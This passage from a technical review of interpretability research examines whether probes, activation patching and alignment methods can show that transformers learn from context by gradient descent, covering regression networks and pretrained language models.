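where c is the direction's covariance with the target, s is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of samples and λ is the ridge penalty. If λ is zero and s is tiny, even a very small c produces a large weight.

Suppose the network uses a direction with s = 4 and c = 2, and ignores another with s = 0.0001 and c = 0.001. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 0.5 on the used direction and 10 on the ignored one. The smallest change to the activations that raises the probe's reading by 1 is then 0.1 along the ignored direction and 0.005 along the used one, so the output barely changes. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01, and the smallest change that raises the reading by 1 includes a move of about 2 along the used direction.

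Small covariances can arise by chance. In a sample of size n, a direction unrelated to the target still has a covariance of around σ√(s/n), where σ is the target's standard deviation. Its unregularised weight is then around σ/√(sn), which grows without limit as s shrinks.

Emneby and colleagues fitted the probe for the three-state source on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so chance cannot explain the result. But a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. A variance that small may be little more than rounding error, and they leave open where the direction's covariance comes from.

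Testing a probe on new data does not reliably reveal that the network does not use the probe's estimate. The test did reveal this in Llama-2-7B, where the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's hardly changed. But on the three-state source, the unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, even though changing its reading had no effect on the output.

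Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one with the lowest intervention error. Very large penalties made interventions worse again. The team used the same data to choose the penalty and to report the error, which may make the ridge probes look slightly better than they are. Even the best ridge probe for Llama-2-7B removed only about half of the intervention error. Still, a failed patch based on an unregularised probe is poor evidence that the network does not use the estimate. The probe that Dai and colleagues used is less likely to cause such a misleading failure, because it keeps only the leading principal components and adds a ridge penalty.

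### Patching the learned rule

Kantamneni and colleagues patched a rule learned from the context, which neither of these studies did. They used their small networks for the task y = wx, where the weight w differs between sequences, so the network can only get it from the examples.

The researchers fitted the reverse of a probe, a map from w and w² to the activations. They used it to generate the activations that should correspond to w = 0.5, and put these into the network. If the network uses w, its prediction divided by x should then be 0.5 for every sequence. This worked fully in 4 of 25 networks, partly in 5, and not at all in 16. In networks that encoded w², some predictions implied a weight of −0.5, which has the same square.

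Low-variance directions probably do not explain the 16 failures, because a map from w to the activations makes only small changes along directions in which the activations barely vary. Many of the smaller networks did not encode w at all, and may have predicted y without calculating w.

Kantamneni and colleagues then trained 25 networks to predict the position x and velocity v of a frictionless mass on a spring. Multiplying the pair (x, v) by a 2 × 2 matrix gives the exact position and velocity one time step later. For example, if the angular frequency is 1 and the time step is a quarter of a period, the next position is v and the next velocity is −x. The frequency and the time step vary between sequences, so the network has to infer the matrix from the context.

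Kantamneni and colleagues compared the exact rule with two approximate numerical methods. Probes could decode the quantities that each method needs, but patching gave the strongest evidence for the exact matrix. When they replaced activations with ones generated from this matrix alone, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, and the errors were about ten times smaller than with the quantities from the other methods. In two networks, they also changed the time step used to calculate the matrix, and the predictions followed the change best when they generated the activations from the exact matrix.

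The other two methods' quantities may be decodable only because they are related to the exact matrix. Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix, and these gave similar decoding scores for those quantities. However, doing better than guessing is easy, and the evidence was much weaker for springs with friction.

They assume predictable steering is possible if and only if the network uses the method in question. Neither direction always holds, because a patch can work through a route the network does not normally use, and it can fail when the network holds the same information elsewhere.

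### Activations that never occur naturally

A patch can make the network appear to use the estimate even when later layers do not use the coordinate that varies with it. Suppose one coordinate of the activations, p, varies with the estimate but has no effect on later layers. Another coordinate, q, is always 0 in normal use, but later layers would add any nonzero value of q to the output. Let the base run have p = 1 and the donor run p = 3, both with q = 0. A direction that weights p and q equally is correlated with the estimate, so it seems reasonable to patch. Replacing the base run's component along this direction with the donor's changes the base activations (p, q) from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The output rises by 1 because q has changed from 0 to 1.

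Emneby and colleagues cite a warning from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that patches can activate such unused pathways. They tried to limit this risk by targeting only valid beliefs on the three-state source and, in Llama-2-7B, copying only values that had occurred. These precautions help, but the example shows that they do not remove the risk. The component along the combined direction took a value that occurs naturally, but the full vector, with q = 1, never occurs. Patching p and q separately exposes the mistake here, because copying p has no effect and q is the same in both runs.

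Another reply is that a patch can be useful even if it works through an unusual pathway, because the disputed method still lets people predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues (2024) made this argument in response to Makelov and colleagues, as summarised in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). It is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know whether the model runs a learning algorithm when nobody intervenes on it.

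Unnatural activations can also make a test miss an estimate that the network does use. Lepori and colleagues changed the activations of their arithmetic network until a non-linear probe decoded a different remainder. The network's answers did not change to match, even for remainders that the network used according to other causal tests. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the changes acted as adversarial examples, which altered the probe's output without altering the information that the rest of the network used.

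### Copies elsewhere in the network

A patch in one place may fail because the network holds the same estimate elsewhere or can calculate it again. Both are plausible in regression. For example, Akyürek and colleagues' probe drew evenly on the later positions, each of which can hold the same weights, so changing one copy might make little difference.

Dai and colleagues found something similar when they patched several positions at once. Replacing the activations at the position from which the model predicts was usually enough to transfer the donor's prediction. When they replaced only the position before it, the output hardly changed. Replacing the four to six positions before the predicting one was often enough, especially in later layers and when single symbols carried little information. The information was therefore spread over several positions, and patching any one of them would have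 understated its importance.

This may also explain why patches in the first three layers failed. Dai and colleagues attribute the failures to later layers bypassing the belief stored there. A patch at one position leaves the base run's symbols unchanged at all earlier positions, so later layers can attend to those symbols and rebuild the base run's belief. An experimenter can test this by patching earlier positions and later layers together, although a larger patch also carries over more than the estimate.

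Researchers can also remove a component instead of changing a value. In a network that performs two arithmetic tasks, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask to find the neurons whose outputs separate the inputs by a given remainder, then switched those neurons off. When they removed the neurons for the remainder that both tasks require, the network failed at both. When they removed those for a remainder that only one task requires, it failed at that task but kept some of its accuracy on the other.

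Removing neurons does not require the experimenter to construct a new value. But it shows only that the neurons matter, not that the network uses the remainder in a particular formula, and the same neurons may have other functions. Copies of the remainder elsewhere in the network could also hide the effect of removing them.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Some networks encode their estimates non-linearly, so finding and changing them may require a more flexible method. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that this flexibility can make the causal test meaningless.

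Distributed alignment search tests whether a network implements a candidate algorithm. The experimenter uses an invertible map φ to turn a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable in the algorithm. The experimenter then swaps those coordinates between two runs, converts the result back into activations and lets the network continue. If the network's output always matches the algorithm's output after the same swap, the two are aligned. The original method allows only linear maps.

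Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible map, a perfect alignment exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task. They mainly assume that the network solves the task, that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, and that every layer has activations leading to each possible output. They also assume that the set of inputs is countable and that there are enough neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

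A sufficiently flexible map can do the algorithm's computation itself, much as a powerful probe can do a regression itself. If a layer preserves the input, the map can compute the algorithm's answer from it and produce activations that make the network give that answer. In a regression network that only stores its examples, such a map could calculate the weight estimate w from them, replace it, and produce activations that lead to the prediction implied by the new w. The network would then seem to use a weight estimate that only the map had calculated.

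In experiments, flexible maps aligned algorithms with networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on working out who receives an object in a short text about two people. The two smallest models failed at this task after full training. But non-linear maps could align algorithms perfectly with models of every size when the models' weights were still random. They measured this on examples they had not used to fit the maps, so a standard held-out test did not expose the problem.

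One response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear alignment was nearly perfect only at the end of training, and it roughly tracked how well the model did the task. A linear test would therefore have distinguished the trained network from the random one. But it would miss estimates that a network encodes non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

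Comparing the trained network with an untrained one partly solves this problem. If the trained network aligns through a much simpler map than a random network of the same design, the difference must come from training. In the experiments, simpler non-linear maps became sufficient for perfect alignment as training went on. The theorem also guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. One of the algorithms tested stayed at about 50% accuracy even with non-linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

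Simple maps do not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute the logical function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. They tested two candidate algorithms on every group of neurons. Both could be matched to the neurons so that every swap gave the right output, and there were 159 such matches in total. In a wider set of small networks trained on logic gates, fewer than 2% had exactly one such match.

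They suggest that researchers either settle for explanations that predict and control a network's behaviour or demand stricter evidence, such as an account of why the parts they leave out do not matter. More demanding tasks may also help. The number of valid explanations fell as they trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four. A regression estimate should be more tightly constrained than a logic gate, because it can take any value and each value must give the right prediction for every query.

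But even if patching w changed the network's output exactly as predicted, this would not show whether the network computed w by matrix inversion or by repeated gradient steps. An experimenter has to examine the computation that produces the estimate to tell these apart.

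## Can a small network's computation be matched to gradient descent?

After training on regression, a network with a single layer of simplified attention carries out one step of gradient descent almost exactly. This is less surprising than it looks, because such a layer can do little else. Deeper networks match related methods that converge faster than gradient descent, and the evidence for these matches comes more from probes and comparisons of error than from the weights.

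### One gradient step as attention

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows how attention can perform a step of gradient descent. The paper uses *linear attention*, which omits the exponential and the normalisation, so the weight on position j is the score qᵢ·kⱼ.

Let the loss over N examples be L(w) = (1/2N) Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². One step with learning rate η gives

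w′ = w + (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ,

which is the earlier formula with η/N in place of 2α. Starting from w = 0, the new weights are (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

Linear attention with keys xᵢ, values yᵢ and query x computes exactly this sum, and the layer's output map supplies the factor η/N. If each token holds an input together with its target, the key and query matrices only have to select the input, and the value matrix only has to select the target. For the earlier points (1, 2) and (2, 5), with η/N = 0.1 and x = 3, the scores are 3 and 6, and the prediction is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 5 × 6) = 3.6, as before.

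The starting weights need not be zero. From w₀, the prediction after one step is

w₀·x + (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x).

The values are now the errors yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ. Each error is a linear function of its own token, so a value matrix that contains w₀ can compute it. The query's token must hold w₀·x from the start. With w₀ = 1, the errors are 1 and 3, and the prediction is 3 + 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 3 × 6) = 5.1. Outer training sets w₀, so w₀ is the same first guess for every task.

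Several layers can perform several steps of gradient descent, one per layer. The second step needs the errors that remain after the first, and the first layer can compute them because it updates every token, not only the query's. At example i, attention uses xᵢ as the query and computes the new prediction w₁·xᵢ, which the layer subtracts from the stored target. Starting from zero weights, the stored targets in the example fall from 2 and 5 to 0.8 and 2.6. An identical second layer uses these as its targets and adds 0.1 × (0.8 × 3 + 2.6 × 6) = 1.8 to the query's prediction, which becomes 5.4. A third layer raises it to 6.3, and further layers bring it closer to the least-squares answer of 7.2.

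This calculation never forms the weight vector w, so an experimenter testing for gradient descent should also check whether the stored targets shrink towards zero from layer to layer.

### Testing a trained layer

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether outer training produces this construction by training a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks and comparing it with the constructed layer. They chose the construction's learning rate by minimizing gradient descent's loss, not by fitting it to the trained layer.

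The two layers made nearly identical predictions and had nearly identical *sensitivities*, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query. If a prediction is linear in the query, its sensitivity is the implied weight vector, so comparing sensitivities resembles the implied weight difference that Akyürek and colleagues used. Von Oswald and colleagues compared both the directions of the sensitivities and their lengths, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

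They then compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. Many settings of the weights define the same layer. For example, doubling the key matrix and halving the query matrix leaves the layer's output unchanged. After correcting for such differences in scale, they averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two originals, whereas averaging networks that work in different ways usually gives one that performs poorly.

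The match also held outside the training conditions. A learning rate that suits small inputs is too large for bigger ones, so a layer that takes gradient steps should fail on bigger inputs just as gradient descent does. When von Oswald and colleagues changed the range of the inputs, the trained, constructed and averaged layers still had the same loss as one another. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to be applied only once, and its loss followed the same curve as the loss from repeated gradient steps.

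### What else could the layer have learned?

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, accepts this match but argues that it is almost inevitable, because one gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation on the query and a linear layer can compute little else.

Writing out what the layer can compute supports the objection. Suppose it attends only to the examples. Its values can mix xᵢ and yᵢ, and its scores can compare either part with the query. Some of the resulting terms stay the same when every target changes sign. The correct answer changes sign in that case, so these terms only add error. All the other terms have the form

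xᵀMXᵀy,

where M is a matrix fixed by outer training. This is one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent from zero, in which a matrix rescales the gradient. If the inputs and the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the best M favours none of them and is a multiple of the identity matrix. Outer training then has only one number to find, the learning rate.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved which M is best. Their theorem assumes one layer of linear attention and noiseless regression with N examples. The inputs come from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the true weights come from a standard Gaussian. In coordinates where Σ is diagonal, let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the inputs. The training loss is lowest when the layer multiplies entry i of (1/N)Xᵀy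 by

1 / ( λᵢ(N + 1)/N + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/N ).

For variances of 4 and 1 and ten examples, the multipliers are 0.20 and 0.63, so the layer takes a larger step in the direction where the inputs vary less. With a thousand examples, the multipliers are 0.25 and 0.99, almost the inverses of the variances. The second term in the denominator shrinks the estimate when there are few examples, much as a ridge penalty does.

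If all the variances are 1, the best estimate is Xᵀy/(N + d + 1), which is a plain gradient step. This estimate is still much less accurate than least squares after 20 examples in four dimensions, as the earlier figures for probing Xᵀy showed.

A theorem about the minimum of the loss does not guarantee that outer training reaches it, but Ahn and colleagues mention a proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) that it does for a single layer. *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* covers noisy regression. Any well-trained layer of this kind will therefore take a gradient step, so the one-layer experiment mainly confirmed that training had succeeded.

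A single step of gradient descent can also be described as Hebb's rule, a model of how the brain stores associations. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, a later study by von Oswald's group, points out that linear attention sums products of values and keys, which is the sum Hebb's rule computes. Starting from zero, one gradient step on squared error gives the same formula. The two methods differ from the second step on, because gradient descent replaces the targets with the remaining errors. The test that applies the trained layer repeatedly is therefore more informative than the tests of a single pass.

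### Deeper networks and curvature correction

A one-layer result does not explain what deeper networks do. When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with several layers of linear attention, these usually did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and their sensitivities no longer matched those of gradient descent. A variant that the researchers called GD++ matched much better. In GD++, each layer also changes the inputs:

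xⱼ ← (I − γXᵀX)xⱼ.

Linear attention can do this by using the inputs as both keys and values. The correction is meant to even out how much the inputs vary in different directions. If XᵀX has eigenvalue s in some direction, the correction multiplies the inputs there by 1 − γs, which shrinks them most where they vary most. In the earlier example with the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 0), the eigenvalues were 2.62 and 0.38, a ratio of about 7. With γ = 0.2, the correction changes these to 0.59 and 0.33, a ratio of less than 2, so a single learning rate works reasonably well in both directions. The correction uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, which brings these networks closer to the second-order methods that Fu and colleagues found to match standard transformers.

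*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* objects that switching from plain gradient descent to GD++ gave the researchers extra quantities to adjust until the candidate fitted. It also asks why one-layer networks did not learn GD++ if it works better. GD++ has no advantage in a one-layer network, because changing the inputs helps only later layers.

The complaint about free quantities is fair, but it is now weaker. The correction adds only the constant γ, and Ahn and colleagues later derived the same rule from the training loss instead of fitting it to a network. They showed that when the inputs vary equally in all directions, GD++ corresponds to a critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. When the inputs vary unequally, the corresponding rule also preconditions each gradient step with a multiple of Σ⁻¹.

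These multi-layer theorems are much weaker than the one for a single layer. They do not show that the critical point is the global minimum, and Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have several critical points. The theorems also hold only for networks in which certain blocks of the weight matrices are zero. In the most restricted case, where the layers cannot change the inputs, the network performs preconditioned gradient descent whatever its remaining weights are, so training it can show which preconditioner it learns but not whether training favors gradient descent over other algorithms.

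Ahn and colleagues checked this in trained weights. They trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional regression with uneven inputs, using five different covariances in separate runs. Each layer's preconditioner approached a multiple of Σ⁻¹ and stayed far from a multiple of the identity matrix, which rules out plain gradient descent. When they let the layers change the inputs too, those changes took the form that GD++ requires, and the step sizes grew with depth. Later layers can take larger steps because the inputs they receive are more even. The loss came close to zero in both versions, so the critical points may well be the global minima.

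Averaging weights was less useful in deep networks, and it failed when von Oswald and colleagues gave every layer its own weights. This failure is hard to interpret because a deep network can rescale or rotate what one layer passes to the next, so two networks could run the same algorithm and still have weights that do not average well.

### Networks trained to predict the next element

In most of the experiments so far, networks were trained directly on regression, and each token held an input with its target. Networks trained on ordinary sequences don't have these advantages, so *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* studies networks trained only to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest task, sₜ₊₁ = W\*sₜ plus noise, where W\* is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Every sequence has a new W\*, so a network cannot memorise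 it.

The network can estimate W\* by regression if it treats (s₁, s₂), (s₂, s₃) and so on as training pairs, but one position must then hold both vectors in a pair. In standard seven-layer transformers, the first layer brought them together. Linear probes recovered the previous vector from that layer's output almost perfectly, but recovered older vectors much less well. The layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous positions, regardless of the data.

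The researchers then let the network see only part of each underlying state. One earlier vector was no longer enough for regression, so the first layer kept information about several. Pairing neighbours is also the first half of what an induction head does, so the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found in language models may prepare data for regression as well as for copying.

To study the later layers separately, the researchers gave some networks ready-made pairs. A single layer of linear attention again learned one gradient step almost exactly. When the researchers fitted the construction's learning rate and starting weights, it reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly.

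Stacking such steps is harder here than in the earlier regression networks, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The error stored at an early example would come from an estimate based on only a few examples, which makes repeated steps biased and slow. The study therefore offers a different construction for deep networks. Most of the layers transform the query x into z = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x, the quantity from the left-to-right reading of the ridge formula, and the network then takes one gradient step.

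A simplified version of this method starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← z + a(x − (XᵀX + λI)z),

where a is a step size. In the example with points (1, 2) and (2, 5), XᵀX is 5 and Xᵀy is 12. With a = 0.1, λ = 0 and x = 3, the values of z are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. Multiplying them by 12 gives predictions of 3.6, 5.4 and 6.3, the same as three steps of gradient descent on w. The two methods agree in this way for any data, so even a layer-by-layer comparison of predictions could not separate them. Their internal states do differ, because gradient descent on w shrinks the stored targets, whereas transforming the query leaves them unchanged.

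The researchers found a very regular structure in the weights of a trained six-layer linear network. They could replace the original 3,200 numbers per attention head with 16 and leave the loss almost unchanged. But they could not map this compressed network exactly onto their construction, so even with a short and accurate description of the weights, they could not tell which algorithm the network runs.

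They used probes instead. Both z and the next vector became easier to decode in later layers and with more context. From this they infer a hybrid algorithm that improves the prediction and evens out the inputs at the same time. The result for z is more specific, because the next vector should become easier to decode in any network that builds up its prediction gradually. Neither result shows that later layers use the information the probes decode.

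The study also found that standard transformers with three and seven layers had nearly the same error at each point in the sequence as three and seven steps of the multi-layer construction. This agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the construction to predict well, not to imitate the networks. But the comparison only covers average error, and different methods can produce similar error curves, as Fu and colleagues' LSTM showed.

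Standard transformers use softmax attention, so the researchers tested whether it behaves like linear attention. They replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first did little harm. The first layer needs the softmax to select neighbouring positions precisely.

Attention in the later layers is nearly linear, which counts against the idea that the network copies from the most similar earlier vector, because such copying requires sharply focused attention. Copying also scales badly with dimension. With the number of examples per dimension held constant, the error of a similarity-based method grew as the dimension increased, while the error of least squares hardly changed.

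Some of the best evidence comes from a mistake the networks made on a task they had not been trained for, because the proposed mechanism implies that particular mistake. The researchers gave the frozen networks an ordinary regression task as a sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. A network that pairs all neighbours will learn from the correct pair (x₁, y₁) but also from the meaningless pair (y₁, x₂). The error rose briefly at the start of the sequence before it fell, and least squares trained on the same mixture of pairs showed the same rise. Placing a specially tuned token after each target reduced the error considerably.

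The study calls the learned process a mesa-optimiser, but the gradient-step construction doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition because its objective is fixed in the wiring. Squared error enters only through the subtraction yᵢ − w·xᵢ. To minimise absolute error instead, the network would have to use only the sign of that difference, and nothing in the context can make it switch. The researchers describe their networks as a toy model and say more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

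### Softmax attention, classification and mirror descent

In the 2022 experiments, softmax attention matched gradient descent less well than linear attention did. Softmax networks generally predicted worse on linear regression and needed more attention heads to predict as well as linear ones. Researchers have since investigated whether a different form of gradient descent matches softmax attention better.

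*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studies classification with cross-entropy, the −log p loss that language models use. Its model is multinomial logistic regression, which computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. One gradient step from zero weights gives the classes the scores (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), where yᵢ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, plus a term that is the same for every class because all classes start out equally probable. The softmax cancels that term and leaves the formula for squared error, so a single step from zero cannot show which of the two losses a network is descending.

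With softmax attention, the weight on example xᵢ for a query x is proportional to exp(xᵢ·x/σ²), where the layer's parameters set the width σ. If all inputs have length 1, this is proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/2σ²), which shrinks as the example gets farther from the query. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the layer as taking a gradient step on a non-linear model that uses this function as its *kernel*, or measure of similarity. The softmax divides each exponential by their sum, so the learning rate depends on the context and is smaller when many examples lie near the query.

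They also trained one-layer networks on an artificial task in which the correct class is that of the nearest hidden prototype. They compared each trained network with the corresponding gradient step by loss, confidence of predictions and sensitivity to the query, and concluded that both the linear and the softmax networks use the constructed solutions. These comparisons are of behaviour, so the same formula can still be interpreted in other ways. A softmax layer of this kind takes a vote among the examples, weighted towards those near the query. One can equally well call that copying from similar examples, and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* gives almost the same formula for an induction head. A learning rate that changes with the query also differs from ordinary gradient descent, which fits one model and uses it for every query.

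Zhang and Cao's result on normalised gradient descent for two-class logistic regression proves where a layer's weights converge during training, not just that suitable weights exist. But they trained the layer to imitate a gradient step, so the result does not show that a network would learn the rule from labelled data alone.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each symbol depends on one of the m symbols before it. The source chooses the symbol g places back with probability λ_g, then draws the new symbol from a table of transition probabilities. The table is the same for all sequences, so the network can store it in its weights. The probabilities λ_g change with every sequence, so the network has to estimate them from the context.

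Ordinary gradient steps could make the probabilities λ_g negative. *Mirror descent* avoids this by multiplying each λ_g by exp(η × the gradient of the data's log-probability) and then rescaling the results to sum to one. Starting from equal probabilities, one step divides the credit for each symbol among the earlier places in proportion to the probability each gave that symbol. If a symbol had probability 0.6 given the symbol one place back and 0.2 given the symbol two places back, the two places receive 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit. The step then averages this credit over the sequence, multiplies it by a constant β and applies a softmax. With average credits of 0.6 and 0.4 and β = 5, the estimates of λ_g are 0.73 and 0.27.

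A three-layer transformer can do this exactly. The first layer assigns the credit, the second averages it, and the third uses the estimated λ_g as its attention weights. D'Angelo and Flammarion found that the attention patterns, learned transition table and predictions of trained networks all closely matched this construction, which is more direct evidence than matching outputs alone. For deeper networks, the evidence is that they performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. D'Angelo and Flammarion also prove that the one-step estimate is a first-order approximation to the Bayesian prediction, so a close match with mirror descent does not rule out a Bayesian description of the same network.

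## Do pretrained language models learn from context by gradient descent?

Nobody has shown that pretrained language models learn from context by gradient descent. The strong version of this claim is that examples in the prompt change a model's behaviour the same way further training on them would. The weak version is that the model takes gradient steps on a much smaller model held in its activations, as some regression networks do. Most experiments on language models have tested the strong version, and their results count against it.

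### Comparing context with fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* is further outer training on a particular task. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. Their argument compares gradient descent with linear attention. Training a linear layer on inputs xᵢ changes its output for a new input x by Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x), where eᵢ is the error signal for xᵢ, scaled by the learning rate. Linear attention to the examples in a prompt adds a sum of the same form, Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), so it has the same effect as changing a weight matrix by Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ.

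The reversal is the weak point because eᵢ has to be an error in gradient descent, whereas the equation holds for any vᵢ the value matrix produces, even one that has nothing to do with an error. The derivation also leaves out the softmax. The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore rests on experiments.

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They ran each model with no examples (*zero-shot*), with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and with no examples in the prompt after fine-tuning on those same examples. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt. They compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning on four measures.

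| Measure | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that context also makes | 86% | 89% | None |
| Cosine similarity of changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Agreement in ranking the examples' tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random rankings |

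The first measure takes the questions that the model got wrong zero-shot but right after fine-tuning, and counts how many it also gets right with examples in the prompt. A high score could mean that both methods tend to correct the same mistakes, or only that the model is accurate with examples in the prompt. On SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences, the smaller model got 70.5% right zero-shot, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. A method that gets only 7.3% wrong must correct at least three quarters of the zero-shot mistakes, whatever its algorithm. The measure also ignores the questions that the model got right with examples in the prompt but wrong after fine-tuning, which made up at least 18.8% of this dataset.

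The second measure is the cosine similarity between the changes that context and fine-tuning make to the attention output at the last token, relative to its zero-shot value. A value of 1 would mean that both changes have the same direction. A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of about 79°, so most of each change is perpendicular to the other, although unrelated directions in such a large space would be even closer to 90°.

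The third measure compares the attention scores that the last token gives to the rest of the query. If context acts like fine-tuning, the scores produced with context should resemble the fine-tuned model's scores more than the original model's. They did in 10 of 12 comparisons, though in some the difference was small.

The fourth measure compares which parts of the examples in-context learning and fine-tuning draw on. A fine-tuned model no longer has the examples in its prompt, so it cannot attend to them. In place of attention weights, Dai and colleagues used dot products between the last token's query vector and the query vectors recorded for the training tokens. The score is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of token pairs that both methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A score of 0.2 means that the methods rank 60% of pairs in the same order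 and 40% in opposite orders.

As further support, Dai and colleagues added a running average of past values to attention, modeled on momentum in gradient descent. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7% in a 350-million-parameter model. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which they note helps language models anyway.

### Untrained models as a baseline

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a stricter baseline. Two changes that the same examples cause in the same architecture may point in more similar directions than random changes do, for reasons unrelated to learning, so they also ran the tests on untrained models. An untrained model cannot learn from context, so any similarity it shows cannot come from an algorithm that outer training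 produced.

The similarity of changes in attention output, averaged over the five datasets reported for this test, was 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. It was 0.124 for a model with trained embeddings and normalisation but otherwise random weights.

They also found that the original measure inflated the similarity, because it scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the zero-shot output. Suppose the zero-shot output is z, context adds r and fine-tuning adds r′. Let these three vectors be at right angles to one another, with r and r′ each √3 times as long as z. The new outputs are then twice as long as z, and after scaling, the two changes are proportional to r − z and r′ − z. Both contain −z, so their cosine similarity is

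‖z‖² / (2‖z‖ × 2‖z‖) = 1/4,

even though r and r′ have nothing in common. Without the scaling, the average similarity across all six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The result for attention scores is less clear. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in these scores instead of the scores themselves, and the trained model averaged 0.22 over the five datasets, against 0.15 for the untrained one. The untrained model was slightly ahead on two datasets and behind on three. So their conclusion that untrained models do at least as well holds for attention outputs but not consistently for attention scores.

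### Information from higher layers

Fine-tuning also uses information that a layer does not have while the model reads a prompt. The gradient for a layer's weights depends on the loss at the end of the network, and therefore on every layer above it. During a forward pass, information only moves upwards, so the change that examples cause at layer 5 cannot depend on the output of layer 6. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint *layer causality*.

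Pretraining could build some information about what the upper layers do into the lower layers, since all the weights are fixed while the model reads its context. But to compute the exact gradient for new examples, the lower layers would have to simulate the upper ones. Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) showed that a transformer can simulate the training of a smaller transformer inside it. Deutch and colleagues knew of no evidence that real models do this.

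They then tried a form of gradient descent that satisfies the constraint. It applies the model's final readout to each layer's attention output, calculates a prediction loss from the result, and updates the layer using only that loss. With this method, average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. Both values are still low, and the new method also makes larger updates, which may explain part of the gain.

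Layer causality does not rule out the weak version of the claim, since a single attention layer can take a gradient step on a small linear model. The similarity measures do not test this version, because they are based on the assumption that every layer changes as if it had taken a gradient step on its own weights.

### The comparison in LLaMA-7B

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish what some transformer could do from what pretrained language models actually do. Hand-built weights and networks trained on regression show only what some transformer could do.

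One argument from Shen and colleagues is that the order of examples affects a language model's output, whereas gradient descent on the average loss over all examples gives the same result in any order. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news classification dataset in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more across orders than they did after fine-tuning. Qwen-7B and GPT-J behaved similarly.

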